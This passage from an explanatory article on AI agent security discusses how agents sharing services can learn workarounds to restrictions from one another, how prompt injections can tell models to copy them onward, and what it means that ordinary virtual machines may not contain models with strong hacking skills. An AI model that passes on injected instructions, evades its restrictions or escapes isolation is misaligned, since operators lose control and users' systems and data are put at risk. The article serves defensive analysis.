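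This is a form of Lampson's confinement problem, with both ends of the channel inside the operator's own system. An agent may also learn from another agent a way around a restriction that it would not have found by itself. Tests of single agents cannot reveal this risk.

Green also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on a prompt injection containing instructions to copy it further. As of September 2026, nobody had seen this happen outside a test. If it did, one poisoned document could affect agents that never opened it.

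Developers could remove the shared service or give each agent a private copy. OpenAI has removed some such services, but communication between isolated tasks is still among the findings of its attack tests. Complete separation is also expensive, and it would defeat the purpose of agents meant to work as a team, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used together on a famous mathematical problem.

Anthropic sees a benefit and a danger in such teams. A helper agent can read untrusted text and return only the facts, much as CaMeL's quarantined model does. But if the main agent trusts a helper's report more than it would trust a web page, an attacker who controls the helper gains influence over the main agent. Treating messages from other agents as untrusted data is safer but slows cooperation.

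### Research models and everyday products

Much of the disagreement comes from evidence about different kinds of agent.

| Claim | Evidence | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard isolation parts hold better than custom ones | Anthropic's experience with three products | Everyday products |
| An ordinary virtual machine is not enough | A tester's trials with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Models with strong hacking skills |
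| Isolation also needs monitoring and a fast stop | OpenAI's incidents in July and September | A laboratory's strongest models during training and testing |
| Separate agents can influence one another through shared services | OpenAI's incident, as Green describes it | Mainly research systems, but also products with teams of agents |
| Agents do harm with permitted actions | *SABER* | Coding agents in everyday use |

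OpenAI stresses that its research settings differ from its customers' settings. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, and it may take huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. The company also restricts its strongest hacking abilities to security professionals and researchers it has vetted. Someone using a coding assistant to fix a test is therefore much more likely to lose data through a broad permission or a careless command than through an escape from a virtual machine.

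The difference may not last, because Anthropic expects to release models similar in ability to Claude Mythos Preview more widely once defences have improved. In April 2026 it decided that Mythos Preview could do too much damage for general release.
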